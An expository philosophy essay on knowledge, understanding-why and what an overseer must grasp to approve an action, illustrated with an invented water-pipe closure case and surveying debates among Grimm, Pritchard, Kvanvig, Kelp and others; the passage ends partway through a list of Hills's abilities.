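# Understanding, knowledge and approval: what a person must grasp to approve an action

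## Knowing, understanding and approving

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and related subjects such as belief, evidence and understanding. For most of the twentieth century, epistemologists worked mainly on the knowledge that some statement is true. Since the 1990s, a growing number have turned to understanding, which people ordinarily think of as harder to gain than knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a student who memorises many facts from a textbook. She knows a lot but seems to understand very little. It is much harder to imagine someone who understands a lot but knows very little. Philosophers disagree about what the student lacks, and some think it is only more knowledge.

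The disagreement matters outside philosophy because many institutions will not let an action go ahead until a particular person has approved it. When a building inspector signs off on a staircase, for example, other people climb it without checking it themselves. Her signature may rest on her own view of how the staircase bears weight or only on the builder's word, and the paperwork looks the same either way. How much she must grasp for her signature to count as approval is a question about both institutions and what knowing and understanding are.

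### The water-pipe example

In an invented case, a water utility supplies one district through two pipes, A and B. Pipe A needs a repair, and the utility's planning system, a program that schedules maintenance, sends the duty manager a request to approve closing it for 36 hours. The pipe can't be closed without that approval. During the closure, all the district's water has to come through pipe B, which carries at most 100 litres a second. The district needs 80, which leaves 20 to spare, so the closure is safe in the sense that the taps will keep running.

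Three managers receive the same request to approve a closure, on the same facts. The planning system is reliable, and all three have years of good evidence that it is. Nora reads only that the closure is safe, believes it and says yes. Idris reads that the closure is safe because pipe B can carry the load, believes it and says yes. Petra compares the demand of 80 with pipe B's capacity of 100. She sees that the closure is safe and that the answer would change if demand rose by more than 25%, and she says yes. If demand had been 101, she would have said no. A change in the facts that would turn a yes into a no is a *reversal condition*, and Petra can state one for her approval.

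All three answers are correct, and the utility's log records them identically. Like the others, Petra relied on other people. She has not measured the flow into the district or tested pipe B, and both numbers came from other people's instruments, but she combined them herself.

### Knowing that and knowing why

Nora's knowledge that the closure is safe is *knowledge-that*, or propositional knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the three conditions that are the usual starting point for defining it: the statement is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The philosophers who first spelled out this analysis, in the twentieth century, were attacking it.

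The best-known attack, made by Edmund Gettier in 1963, relies on accidents. Suppose the planning system takes its demand figure from a gauge that jammed last week at 80, and tonight's true demand happens to be 80. Nora's belief is true and her grounds are good, but she is right by luck, and most epistemologists would not call that knowledge. There was never much argument about cruder flukes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes Keith Lehrer and Marshall Swain, who both deny that a lucky guess is knowledge. Epistemologists have not agreed in sixty years on the exact wording of the condition that rules out luck, but a rough version is enough for Nora: knowledge-that is true belief held on good grounds and not by accident.

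Because truth is one of its conditions, knowledge is *factive*, which means that a person can know something only if it is true. Nobody knows that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 American presidential election, because she lost. Her supporters were confident on the eve of the vote, but they did not know she would win. Belief is not factive, since people can believe false things. People sometimes use "know" loosely. A hiker rescued from a forest may say she "knew" she was going to die, when she was only convinced of it. If pipe B had a hidden blockage and could pass only 70 litres a second, Nora would believe that the closure was safe on the same grounds she has now, but she would not know it.

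Nora's knowledge came by *testimony*, the philosophers' word for being told something, in speech or in writing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a traveller comes to know that the next train arrives at 4:15 by hearing it from another person. People learn much of what they know this way. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, whose list appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, points out that many people have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood, and have made none of the observations that show the stars to be immensely distant. Whether a line of text from a program counts as testimony in the full sense, with a speaker who vouches for the claim, is a separate question, but Nora relies on the line much as the traveller relies on the other person's word.

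Unlike Nora, Idris has *knowledge-why*, meaning that he knows which fact is the reason. Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* gives the standard account, which goes back to Aristotle. To know why something is so is to know that it is so because of something else. A cook knows why her eyes are watering if she knows that they are watering because she is chopping onions. This makes knowing why a kind of knowing that, and epistemologists usually treat knowing who and knowing whether the same way. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, knowing who is due to visit is knowing, of some particular person, that he or she is due to visit. Idris knows that the closure is safe because pipe B can carry the load. He too learned this by testimony, in one sentence.

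### Understanding why, and understanding a system

From that one sentence, Idris may have very little idea how the reason supports the action. He may not know pipe B's limit or how close demand is to it. In *The Value of Understanding*, Grimm (2011) adapts an example of Duncan Pritchard's to describe a house owner in the same position. A reliable fire chief tells the owner that his house burned down because of faulty wiring, so the owner now knows the cause. But if he cannot see how faulty wiring might cause a fire, it seems that he still does not understand why the house burned down.

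The owner lacks *understanding-why*, a grasp of how the reason bears on what it explains. Grimm's other illustration is of physics students who can write down Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, and so do well on the rote part of a test, but fail the part where they have to apply it to particular cases. Petra can apply what she knows, and would say that the closure is still safe at a demand of 90 but not at 110. She has hold of a *dependence relation*, in which one thing is as it is because of another, so that changing the second can change the first. Philosophers call this hold a *grasp*, but the term doesn't explain what the hold is. They disagree about whether Petra's state differs in kind from Idris's or is only more of the same knowledge.

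Most writers take understanding-why to be factive, as knowledge is. Suppose a homeowner believes that an arsonist burned down his house, when the wiring actually caused the fire. Even if his explanation is coherent, he does not understand why he lost the house. Pritchard makes this argument, and few have disputed it.

Besides understanding why a single fact is true, a person can understand a whole subject or object, such as politics, an engine or the American Civil War. This is called *objectual understanding*, because the verb is followed by an object or a subject matter rather than a "that" or a "why". Grimm suggests thinking of the object as a system whose parts depend on one another in various ways. For the utility, the system is the water network, including its pumps and reservoirs, its morning peak, and the hilltop streets where pressure fails first. Petra can do her sum without understanding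 any of this. A colleague who understood the network might look at the same two figures and ask whether demand is 80 all day or only at midnight, and what the weather will be over the 36 hours. She could understand the network without ever having heard of tonight's request.

Some philosophers hold that understanding is less closely tied to truth when its object is a whole subject. Elgin (2023), in *An Anatomy of Understanding*, argues that objectual understanding cannot consist of true beliefs alone, because science conveys understanding through models and deliberate distortions. The figure of 80 litres a second is a small example of such a distortion, since no district draws water at a perfectly steady rate.

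### How understanding came back

The word "epistemology" comes from the Greek *epistēmē*, which translators long rendered as "knowledge". From the late 1970s, Julius Moravcsik, Myles Burnyeat, Julia Annas and others argued for "understanding" instead. They reasoned that knowledge, as modern philosophers conceive it, is easy to acquire and can consist of isolated facts. A person can know that it is raining by looking, without knowing why. Plato and Aristotle prized something harder to acquire, whose parts were connected. In Aristotle's example, a healer who has seen a remedy work on Callias and Socrates can predict that it will work on the next patient with the same illness, but only a doctor who also knows why it works has the understanding Aristotle sought.

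"Understanding" does not fit *epistēmē* perfectly either. Salmieri, Bronstein and colleagues note in *Episteme, demonstration, and explanation* (2013) that Aristotle requires the possessor of *epistēmē* to be immovable in his conviction, which is a demand for certainty as much as for explanation. They also note that he counts *epistēmē* as one type of *gnōsis*, his broadest word for knowledge. On their reading, he would have thought that learning a thing's cause improves one's knowledge of the thing itself, rather than adding a further fact. Someone who learns that ice is water made solid by the absence of heat knows the ice better than someone who has merely touched it. An Aristotelian might say that Petra and Nora both know that the closure is safe, and that Petra knows it better.

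We can only guess why later philosophers lost interest in understanding. Scepticism may have drawn their attention to single beliefs, since it threatens even the plainest of them. Europe's wars of religion may have done the same by making it urgent to sort good claims to knowledge from bad ones. Grimm adds that epistemologists may have got stuck because knowledge proved so difficult to define. Philosophers of science had a different reason. Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation shaped the subject in the 1960s, associated understanding with a feeling, and he observed that a poor explanation can produce that feeling as well as a good one. A firm line between the two came only in 2004, when Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. So Idris may well feel that he understands after reading his one sentence, even if he doesn't.

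Elgin and Zagzebski were among the philosophers who did most to revive philosophical interest in understanding. In *Considered Judgment*, Elgin (1996) started from science and the arts, where metaphor, fiction and even emotion often advance understanding without adding to established truths. In *Recovering Understanding*, Zagzebski (2001) drew on ancient Greek philosophy and proposed that understanding is the comprehension of structures that are not made up of sentences, such as a car, a piece of music or a person's character, which is why a diagram can help where a paragraph fails.

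Jonathan Kvanvig came to the subject of understanding through a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. A traveller with a merely true belief about the road to Larissa gets there as surely as one who knows the way, so it is unclear why knowledge is worth more. In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Kvanvig looked for the extra value in each component of knowledge, and Riggs's review of the book retraces the search. Kvanvig argued that being produced by a reliable process adds nothing to the value of a true belief, because people value reliable processes only for the true beliefs they produce. The clauses that epistemologists add to exclude Gettier's cases of accidentally true belief do worse, since each one makes the definition more intricate and leaves it less clear why anyone should care about knowledge defined that way. Kvanvig doubted that the puzzle had a solution for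 knowledge. He thought understanding did better, and he defined it as "a body of information together with the grasping of explanatory connections". Riggs found the argument about knowledge persuasive but the account of understanding unfinished, chiefly because Kvanvig had said so little about what grasping is.

Grimm later made the comparison of value more exact. The sensible comparison is between understanding something and having the corresponding knowledge about the same thing, as with Petra and Idris. No one has to believe that understanding why a feather drifted one way and not another is worth more than every piece of knowledge.

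### Assent, approval and consent

Philosophers often describe belief as a kind of assent, or saying "Yes" to the content of a statement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. In the pipe case, *assent* means saying yes to a request, on whatever basis, and a person can do that without believing anything in particular. All three managers assent, and so does anyone who ticks the box under terms and conditions without reading them.

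*Approval* is a yes that a person gives as her own judgement that an action may go ahead. An inspector who signs for a staircase gives such a judgement, and people rely on it when they use the stairs, whereas a householder who signs for a parcel makes no judgement about its contents. The duty manager's role is like the inspector's. She is an *overseer*, someone whose approval an action needs before it happens, while someone or something else proposes it and carries it out. An overseer who said yes to every request without reading it would only be assenting. All three managers do more than that, which makes them hard to classify.

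*Consent* is a yes by which a person waives a right of her own, and so permits what would otherwise wrong her. A patient's consent, for example, permits an operation that would otherwise be an assault. The manager's yes is not consent, because the taps that might run dry belong to the residents, and nobody has asked them. How much a person must understand for her consent to be valid is a separate question, and the answer may not apply to approval, since a patient who trusts her surgeon's word risks her own body, while Nora risks other people's water.

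Still, Nora knows that the closure is safe, and acting on what one knows is not usually a fault. But she would have said yes just as readily on a night when the system's line was wrong. Idris could give an inquiry the correct reason for his decision, but he could not say what level of demand would have made it a bad one. Petra could, but she took both her figures on trust, and an exacting critic might want to know why she did not also ask about the morning peak. Which of the three approve the closure, rather than merely assent to it?

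## Whether understanding why is a kind of knowledge

Idris and Petra both know why the closure is safe, yet Petra seems better placed to approve it. On one account, she just knows more: she knows two flow figures, and what follows from them, that he does not. On a rival account, she is in a different kind of state, which Idris would not reach just by learning more facts. The answer matters in practice to the utility, because it can easily send Idris more facts.

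Philosophers call the view that understanding-why is a kind of knowledge *reductionism*. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* traces it back at least to Aristotle. Its best-known modern slogan comes from the philosopher of science Peter Lipton, who says understanding is "not some sort of super-knowledge, but simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". In the simplest version, a person understands why p if and only if she knows that p because of q, where q is the cause of p. For example, a customer in a coffee shop understands why the coffee spilled if she knows that it spilled because a knee bumped the table.

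This works only if "cause" is used somewhat broadly. Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, but his death did not act on her physically, as a knee acts on a table when it pushes it. Grimm is willing to count any dependence relation as a cause, and he thinks the choice between "cause" and "dependence" is only a choice of words. The pipe case also needs the broad sense, because pipe B's capacity makes the closure safe without pushing anything.

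When Grimm (2006) surveyed the field in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, philosophers of science and epistemologists hardly discussed understanding with each other. Philosophers of science disagreed about whether understanding comes from knowing causes or from knowing laws, but they rarely doubted that it comes from knowing something. Nearly every epistemologist who had thought hard about understanding, including Elgin, Zagzebski and Kvanvig, denied this. Since then, the view that understanding is a kind of knowledge has gained defenders among epistemologists, notably Sliwa (2015), in *Understanding and Knowing*, and Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*.

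Baumberger's *Types of understanding* (2011) distinguishes two claims. Understanding-why is a kind of knowledge if nobody can understand why something is so without knowing why. It is identical to knowledge-why only if, in addition, nobody can know why without understanding why. So a person who knows why her house burned down but doesn't understand why would show only that the two are not identical, and understanding-why could still be a kind of knowledge. To refute that claim, a critic needs an example of someone who understands why without knowing why. Critics have offered examples of both kinds, and Pritchard's *Knowledge and Understanding* (2014) concludes that knowledge of causes is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

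### Knowing the cause without understanding

Grimm retells Pritchard's house fire case with his own young son in the owner's place. A reliable fire chief has told the boy, in words he can follow, that faulty wiring caused the fire, so the boy seems to know why the house burned down. But he can't see how faulty wiring might start a fire, so Pritchard denies that he understands why it burned down.

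Someone can also know that a strip of litmus paper changed colour because it touched acid, but not understand why it changed colour. The moral philosopher Alison Hills imagines a person who learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because modern farming makes animals suffer. This person may have no answer when asked about fish or about animals reared in better conditions.

In Baumberger's example, a climate scientist tells someone that the world has warmed mainly because of rising concentrations of greenhouse gases. According to Baumberger, the listener believes the right cause but doesn't grasp how the gases could warm anything. The listener also can't defend the explanation if challenged, except by saying that an expert gave it. Someone who understands can defend the explanation itself. These two gaps are easy to confuse because people who learn a cause from a single sentence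 usually have both, as Idris does.

A defender of reductionism might say that the boy doesn't know the cause either, perhaps because he is only repeating the chief's words without understanding them, or believes only that whatever the chief said is true. Grimm takes the suggestion seriously and points out that it would help his side, since then nobody could know a cause without at least some understanding. Pritchard replies that the example doesn't depend on the person being a child. That seems right, as one of Grimm's own examples shows. His 1991 Volkswagen starts one day with every gauge dead, and a mechanic tells him that the cause is a bad ignition switch. Grimm has excellent reason to believe this, and he is an adult who knows what an ignition switch is, but he can't see how a bad one would kill the gauges.

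### Onions and degrees of understanding

In his later paper, Grimm distinguishes two ways the boy might take the chief's word. He might accept it and repeat it to his friends without thinking further. Or he might see how the wiring and the fire are connected, and so realise that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. Grimm grants that the boy does not understand in the first case. In the second, the boy knows the cause in a fuller way, and Grimm holds that this kind of knowledge is understanding.

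Pritchard would presumably want more, since the boy still can't say what it was about the wiring that started the fire. Grimm replies that when he chops onions and his eyes water, he thinks he understands why, because he knows that the onions are responsible and not the time of day or the colour of his shirt. A chemist could add that chopping releases certain sulphur compounds, and could predict that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect. The chemist understands more than the cook, but it seems wrong to say that the cook doesn't understand at all. Grimm asks why the chemist's explanation should be enough for understanding if the cook's is not. Someone could insist on an explanation in terms of basic physics, and by that standard people would understand very little of what they think they understand.

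This is a good argument that understanding comes in degrees, but the cook isn't much like the boy. She has chopped onions and carrots before, and has noticed when her eyes water and when they don't. The boy may never have thought about wiring. If all he can add is that sound wiring would have saved the house, he may be getting that from the word "because" alone, and he would say the same of any cause the chief had named.

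Sliwa has a more direct reply. According to Palmira in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, she holds that a person understands why something is so if and only if they have enough knowledge of why it is so. On this view, the fire chief understands the fire better than the boy because he knows more, for example about how wires fail and why houses catch fire. The boy has some understanding, but very little. Ross reports in *Is Understanding Reducible?* that Sliwa compares her view to one that many philosophers hold about the mind. They think that two people can differ mentally only if they differ physically, and she thinks that two people can differ in understanding only if they differ in what they know.

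If understanding comes in degrees, then whether the boy "understands" depends partly on how much understanding the speaker requires. Kelp builds this into his account of understanding whole subjects. Primary school teachers discussing an exam may truly say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, while a committee hiring a biology professor would rightly deny it of the same child. For Kelp, the most complete understanding of a subject is complete and well-connected knowledge of it, and everyone else's understanding is better or worse depending on how close it comes to this. The knowledge must be well connected because someone could learn each fact about a subject from a different informant and never put any two of them together.

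Baumberger doubts that knowledge alone can provide understanding of why something happened. He thinks that even minimal understanding involves some ability to explain how the effect depends on the cause, and to work out what would have happened had the cause been different. The listener in his climate example lacks this ability. Giving the listener more facts would not be enough, since a person may know a fact and be unable to apply it to a new case.

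Grimm himself had made a similar point in 2006. "One can pile up assents as high as you like," he wrote, "without getting a grasping." Suppose a teacher tells a student that a certain proof explains a theorem. The student believes it but asks how, and the teacher says the key is that one element is divisible by another. The student believes that too, and still doesn't see why the theorem holds. The teacher can keep adding explanations, and the student can believe each one without ever following the proof.

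Grimm nevertheless remained a reductionist, because he thinks people can know the same thing in different ways. A person can learn from a calculator that 207 plus 86 is 293, or can work it out and see why it must be so. Either way, the person knows the answer. Philosophers call the second kind of knowledge *a priori*, meaning that it does not rest on observation or on anybody's word. Nobody concludes from this difference that a priori knowledge isn't knowledge. Grimm thinks understanding is likewise a kind of knowledge-why, in which a person grasps the explanation as well as accepting it.

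The comparison seems to me the best point on the reductionist side, but it concedes a good deal. According to Lipton's slogan, understanding needs nothing beyond more knowledge, but Grimm also requires a grasp. Some reductionists think this is a very small concession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Emily Sullivan's argument that ordinary knowledge already involves abilities. For example, a driver knows that the light is red only if she would have noticed had it been another colour. Kareem Khalifa, a philosopher of science, accepts that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial". They are the ones scientists use whenever they test rival explanations and reject the bad ones.

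Pritchard calls Grimm's proposal ingenious but rejects it. In his own account, understanding is a cognitive achievement, something a person gets right through her own ability. When a fire chief tells a boy about the wiring, most of the credit for the boy's true belief goes to the chief. This account fits the fire case well, but it may be too strict elsewhere. A man who finds that his tumble-dryer has stopped because somebody unplugged it seems to understand why it stopped, even though he has hardly achieved anything.

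The two sides now agree about nearly everything in the boy's situation. He can name the cause but, unlike the chief, can't say how it worked. The two sides still disagree about whether to call this a little understanding or none, and about whether the chief's advantage is entirely a matter of knowing more. For Idris, the label matters less than the gap between the boy and the chief, which both sides recognise.

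### The lucky historian

If the boy's case succeeds, it shows that some people know why without understanding, but not that anyone understands without knowing. Critics have appealed to luck to argue for the second claim.

Kvanvig describes a reader who has learned from a book why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth to the late nineteenth century. She can answer any question on the subject correctly, and she isn't guessing. But most of the other history books were full of mistakes, and she had no reason to prefer the one she picked up, so she could easily have ended up with many false beliefs. Many epistemologists would therefore say that her beliefs about the Comanches aren't knowledge. Kvanvig thinks that she still understands why they dominated the region. He argues that people judge knowledge by how a belief is connected to the world and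 whether it is true only by chance, but judge understanding by whether someone sees how the pieces of information fit together.

Kvanvig later offered a stranger case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A dyslexic reader has a book about the Comanches that is wrong throughout, but by extraordinary luck her misreadings turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig thinks she too can understand the subject.

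Pritchard believes that these stories mix two kinds of luck. In *Gettier luck*, something goes wrong between the person and the fact, and a second accident puts it right. The jammed gauge that happens to show the true demand and the miraculous misreading are both cases of this. In *environmental luck*, nothing goes wrong between the person and the fact, but her surroundings could easily have misled her. The standard example comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A driver passes through a district where people have put up barn fronts with nothing behind them. He looks at the one real barn and correctly thinks that it is a barn. His eyes are working, but at almost any other point on the road he would have been fooled.

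Pritchard holds that both kinds of luck destroy knowledge but only Gettier luck destroys understanding. Suppose many people are offering plausible explanations of why a house burned down, and all but one of them are wrong. The owner happens to ask the one honest, well-informed person, and follows the explanation. On Pritchard's view, the owner understands why the house burned down but doesn't know why, because he could easily have asked someone who was wrong. Hills agrees with him about such cases. Pritchard thinks Kvanvig took understanding to be compatible with Gettier luck too only because he hadn't distinguished the two kinds. Baumberger distinguishes them and still sides with Kvanvig. He argues that even if a book rests on inventive guesswork, a reader understands if their explanation is correct and they can explain and defend it.

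### Whether luck spoils understanding too

Grimm thinks luck affects understanding in the same way it affects knowledge. In one of his cases, the CIA slips a drug into Albert's coffee, and Albert hallucinates his dog bumping into a table and knocking a vase to the floor. At that moment, his dog really does bump the table, and the vase falls. Albert is right about what made the vase fall. Yet he doesn't seem to understand why it fell, since the drug could as easily have made him hallucinate a cat or a frisbee knocking it over.

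In another case, a blacksmith regularly heats his anvil until a chestnut lying on it is about to burst, and times his hammer to touch the nut at that moment, so that the hammer seems to shatter it. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer actually shatters the nut. Becky, who is watching, correctly concludes that the blow did it, but she would have drawn the same conclusion on the other days and been wrong. Grimm denies that she understands why the nut shattered, even though she is right this time.

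Grimm then returns to the history book and asks where its contents came from. In one case, the author explains Comanche success by a barter economy that supposedly made the Comanches cunning and competitive, but bases this on a single example. Even if the explanation is true, the author does not understand why the Comanches succeeded, and it is hard to see how a reader could get from the book an understanding that its author lacked. In another case, the author offers no explanations and has invented the facts, which all happen to be correct, and a clever reader works out the explanation for herself. Grimm grants that she has accomplished something, but not that she understands why the Comanches dominated the plains, because that would require a firmer connection to the Comanches.

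The remaining case is the honest book on a shelf of bad ones, where Pritchard thinks the reader has understanding without knowledge. Grimm answers that the reader may well have knowledge too. He borrows a case from John Hawthorne, in which six children each pick a book at random to look up the capital of Austria, and five of the books are wrong. When asked which child knows the capital, people tend to pick the one whose book gave Vienna, although that child was lucky. People would be less willing to credit the child with knowledge if the child had first read twenty other books full of lies and believed them all. But Grimm thinks that if the reader of the one honest Comanche book had first read and believed that many bad books, people would also be less willing to say that the reader understood it, so the two judgements change together.

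Kelp reaches the same conclusion with a different example. A parent picks a school because it has the nicest building, and it happens to be the only one in the neighbourhood that teaches evolution rather than creationism. The daughter could easily have learned many falsehoods elsewhere, but nobody would say that she therefore knows nothing about the origin of species. She seems more like the Comanche reader than Goldman's driver does, because she and the reader have taken in a whole connected subject, while the driver has only glimpsed a barn.

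So environmental luck makes a weak case against reductionism. It may leave understanding intact, but then it seems to leave knowledge intact as well. Gettier luck is a more serious test, because very few philosophers think that knowledge survives it. Grimm later became less confident about whether understanding does. He finds that, in judging whether somebody knows a cause in his fuller sense, he too looks at whether she sees the connections, and not at how she came to see them. Perhaps, he suggests, that sort of knowledge tolerates luck as well. Knowing how to do something is similar, since nobody says that a cyclist can't ride because she learned by a fluke. Understanding would then still be a kind of knowledge, but not the familiar kind that reductionists had hoped to explain it with.

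### Same beliefs, different sources

It is hard to say whether a lucky person understands at all. Ross and Kelp both recommend asking which of two people understands better, which may be easier to judge. Both compare people with exactly the same beliefs, but they reach opposite verdicts.

Kelp compares a biologist with the leader of a sect. The biologist has carefully researched a phenomenon and worked out a theory of it. The sect leader has made up both a theory and the data to go with it, out of superstition, wishful thinking and self-interest. By an incredible coincidence, the two end up with the same theory and the same beliefs. Kelp grants that they understand the theory equally well, but he thinks the biologist understands the phenomenon better, because the sect leader's inventions have no connection with it. Kvanvig measures understanding only by how true, informative and coherent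 a person's beliefs are, so he would have to rank the two equal.

Ross imagines Annie and Brian, who start with the same knowledge. Both know that methane heats the planet and that supporting the petroleum industry is wrong because it harms the environment. Neither has thought about meat. Annie then reads in a newspaper she knows to be reliable that the meat industry produces methane. Brian reads much the same thing on a conspiracy website. Both infer that eating meat is wrong for the same reason that supporting the petroleum industry is. Annie knows that the meat industry produces methane, while Brian merely believes it and happens to be right. Yet Ross thinks that they now understand equally well why eating meat is wrong, and better than their friend Carl, who has read nothing. If Ross is right, a belief that isn't knowledge has improved Brian's understanding, so understanding cannot consist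 only of what a person knows.

A reductionist could answer that Annie understands better because her source is better. Ross doubts this because reliability comes in many grades between a good newspaper and a conspiracy website, and it would be odd if a person's understanding rose and fell with each grade when neither she nor anyone else could see the difference.

Kelp is concerned with understanding a whole phenomenon, and his sect leader invents what he believes, while Brian only trusts the wrong website. But I don't think these differences explain the opposite verdicts. Ross is struck that Annie and Brian would give the same explanation to anyone who asked, while Kelp is struck that the sect leader would have believed any other theory he had made up. A person can be good at using an explanation even if she came by it in a way that had nothing to do with its truth. Whether she understands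 depends on whether the word is supposed to describe her ability to use the explanation or how she came by it, and people may use it for both.

### Misleading evidence

Finn Dellsén has a different argument that understanding doesn't need knowledge. Suppose someone correctly explains to a woman how a car engine works, and she later gets misleading evidence that her informant, who is in fact reliable, is unreliable. Epistemologists call such evidence a *defeater*. On the usual view, if she goes on believing the explanation in spite of it, she no longer knows that it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dellsén thinks she still understands the engine. Ross makes the same point about Annie. Suppose she learns that the edition of the newspaper she read was full of errors, but stubbornly goes on believing the story. She may lose her knowledge about methane, but her grasp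 of why eating meat is wrong seems unaffected.

Reductionists have a reply to this case that they did not have to the case of the lucky reader. Ross notes that some epistemologists reject the usual view of defeaters, and reductionists who agree with them can say that a person who ignores misleading evidence is unreasonable but still knows. Even if Dellsén's conclusion is right, the woman now has good reason to doubt her explanation of the engine, though she can still give it, and she ought to check it if somebody's safety depends on it.

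### Whose intuitions

Nearly every step in this dispute relies on what people would say about an invented case. Hawthorne's report about the children draws on his own experience with audiences. Palmira notes that Sliwa also bases part of her case on intuitions about how people use "understanding why" and "knowing why". Wilkenfeld and others (2018) and Carter and others (2019) therefore ran experiments to test whether people really do judge that understanding is compatible with luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the support they found as mixed.

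The mixed results are unsurprising. Baumberger remarks that intuitions about these cases vary strongly, partly because the cases are so unlikely. Guesswork almost never produces a wholly correct account of something as complicated as global warming, so nobody has had much practice in judging a person who learned about it from such a book. The experiments don't justify either side in claiming to know what "we" would say about lucky understanding.

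### The party that wants the yes

Zagzebski also holds that understanding is transparent: a person can know something without knowing that she knows it, but she can't understand something without understanding that she understands it. Grimm replies with the example of a broken refrigerator. You open it, find it dark and warm, notice that it is unplugged, and think you understand why it stopped. But perhaps it short-circuited, and somebody then unplugged it for fear of fire. The mistaken explanation seems just as clear to you as the correct one would have. So an approver who finds an explanation convincing has learned little about whether it is true, and she has to ask where it came from.

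In a footnote, Grimm gives another version of the story about the vase. Albert's roommate Stan remembers little of the night before and wrongly thinks he broke the vase. To avoid the blame, he makes up a story about the dog that happens to be exactly right, and his listener believes it. This is Gettier luck, and it arises in a plausible way. Stan benefits from the explanation and would have told the same story if the dog had been asleep all night.

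Approvers often get their explanations from someone in Stan's position, because the person who wants to carry out an action usually also explains why it should go ahead. Suppose a contractor wants to close pipe A and gets paid only if the closure happens. He tells Petra that demand is 80 and that pipe B can carry 100. He knows pipe B's capacity, but he made up the demand figure, which happens to be right. Petra compares the two figures and approves the closure. She can still say that she would have refused if demand had been 101. Kvanvig could say that she understands why the closure is safe, but Grimm would deny it.

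Whoever is right about that, her reversal condition has no effect on her decision. If demand had been 110 that night, the contractor would still have written 80, and Petra would still have said yes. This does no harm on one night when demand really is 80. But suppose she gets a hundred such requests from him, and demand is really above 100 on five of those nights. She will approve all five, with a correct sum each time, and the taps will run dry. To stop those closures, she would need a demand figure from somebody who isn't paid for them, rather than a better understanding of them.

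## What it takes to grasp how one thing depends on another

Reductionists and their critics agree that Petra grasps how the safety of the closure depends on demand and on what pipe B can carry, and that Idris does not. This dependence exists in the pipes whether or not anyone has noticed it, so it helps to explain what dependence is before explaining what Petra's grasp of it consists in.

### Changing one thing to see whether another changes

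The philosopher of science James Woodward explains dependence through *interventions*, and Grimm and others who write about understanding draw on his work. To intervene on X is to change X and nothing else, except what changes as a result. Y depends on X if some intervention on X would change Y. For example, while pipe A is shut, the district's taps depend on pipe B, because closing B would stop the water.

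Things that merely go together do not pass this test. A pressure gauge in the control room may drop every time the taps run low, but pushing the needle down with a finger would not stop a single tap. The reading depends on the water, not the other way round. So people can often infer one thing from another without the first depending on the second. Khalifa mentions the stock example of a flagpole and its shadow in *EMU Defended*. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can work out the pole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Removing the shadow with a spotlight would not change the pole's height, whereas sawing a metre off the pole would shorten the shadow.

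The definition requires only that *some* change to X would make a difference. The closure is safe at any level of demand up to 100, so a rise from 80 to 90 doesn't affect its safety. Its safety still depends on demand, because a rise to 101 would make it unsafe. So a person can know that one thing depends on another without knowing how large a change would make a difference.

Dependence can also change with circumstances. Suppose pipe A could supply the whole district by itself. On an ordinary night, somebody could shut pipe B without any household noticing, so the taps would not depend on B. Once the utility closes A, the taps need B, so the closure the manager approves creates the dependence that makes it risky. Someone who had watched the network only on ordinary nights would never have seen that dependence.

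Some kinds of dependence are not causal, and nobody could test them by intervening. Grimm borrows two examples from David-Hillel Ruben, that St Francis was a good man because he was benevolent and that a painting is beautiful because of its colour composition. We can at least imagine St Francis without his benevolence and ask whether he would still have been good. Dellsén, in *Beyond Explanation*, suggests that a mathematical theorem may depend on an axiom in yet another way, and in that case it is hard even to say what changing the axiom would mean. Interventions give causal dependence a clear meaning, but for other kinds of dependence they offer only an analogy, though often a useful one.

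### More than one more belief

A person can know all the relevant facts without having put them together. Grimm imagines knowing that his son has broken out in hives and is struggling to breathe, and that the boy has just eaten peanuts, but failing to connect the two. He seems to be missing one more belief, that the boy is ill *because* he ate the peanuts. Idris has the corresponding belief about the closure, but he still can't say what would have happened at a different level of demand.

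The tortoise in a dialogue by Lewis Carroll is like Grimm's student who believes every step of a proof without following it. He grants Achilles every premise of an argument, even the premise that the conclusion follows from the others, but still does not accept the conclusion. According to Grimm, thinking about this story led the philosopher Laurence BonJour to change his mind about what people see when they see that something must be so. BonJour came to think that they see the relation itself, such as how a surface's being red all over excludes its being green, and then form the belief that it holds.

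Grimm says something similar about causes. A person who grasps a cause sees how changes in one thing would lead, or fail to lead, to changes in another, so she can answer what Woodward calls "What if things were different?" questions. Robert Nozick similarly wrote that explanation shows a thing's actual connections, while understanding places it in "a network of possibility". Petra knows that the closure is safe at the actual demand of 80, and she also knows whether it would have been safe had demand been different.

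### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills describes this grasp as *cognitive control*. Her example is the belief that giving to charity is right because people in great need have a claim on our help. I could accept this on somebody's word with only a dim sense of how their claim makes giving right. To understand it, I would have to be able to work with that relation.

She spells this out as six abilities, which Morita (2024) quotes in full in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*. Suppose that p is true and that q is the reason why. In Petra's case, p is that the closure is safe, and q is that demand, at 80, is within pipe B's capacity of 100. Someone who understands why p believes that p is true and that q is the reason why, and, in the right sort of circumstances, can do all of the following.

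1. *Follow someone else's explanation of why p.* When an engineer remarks that B has room for another 20 litres a second, Petra sees what this has to do with the closure.
2. *Explain why p in her own words.* She can tell the night shift that all the water will go through B, and that B will still have a fifth of its capacity to spare.
3. *Conclude that p, or that p is probable, from the information that q.* Petra could have reached "safe" from the two figures if the planning system had sent her no verdict.
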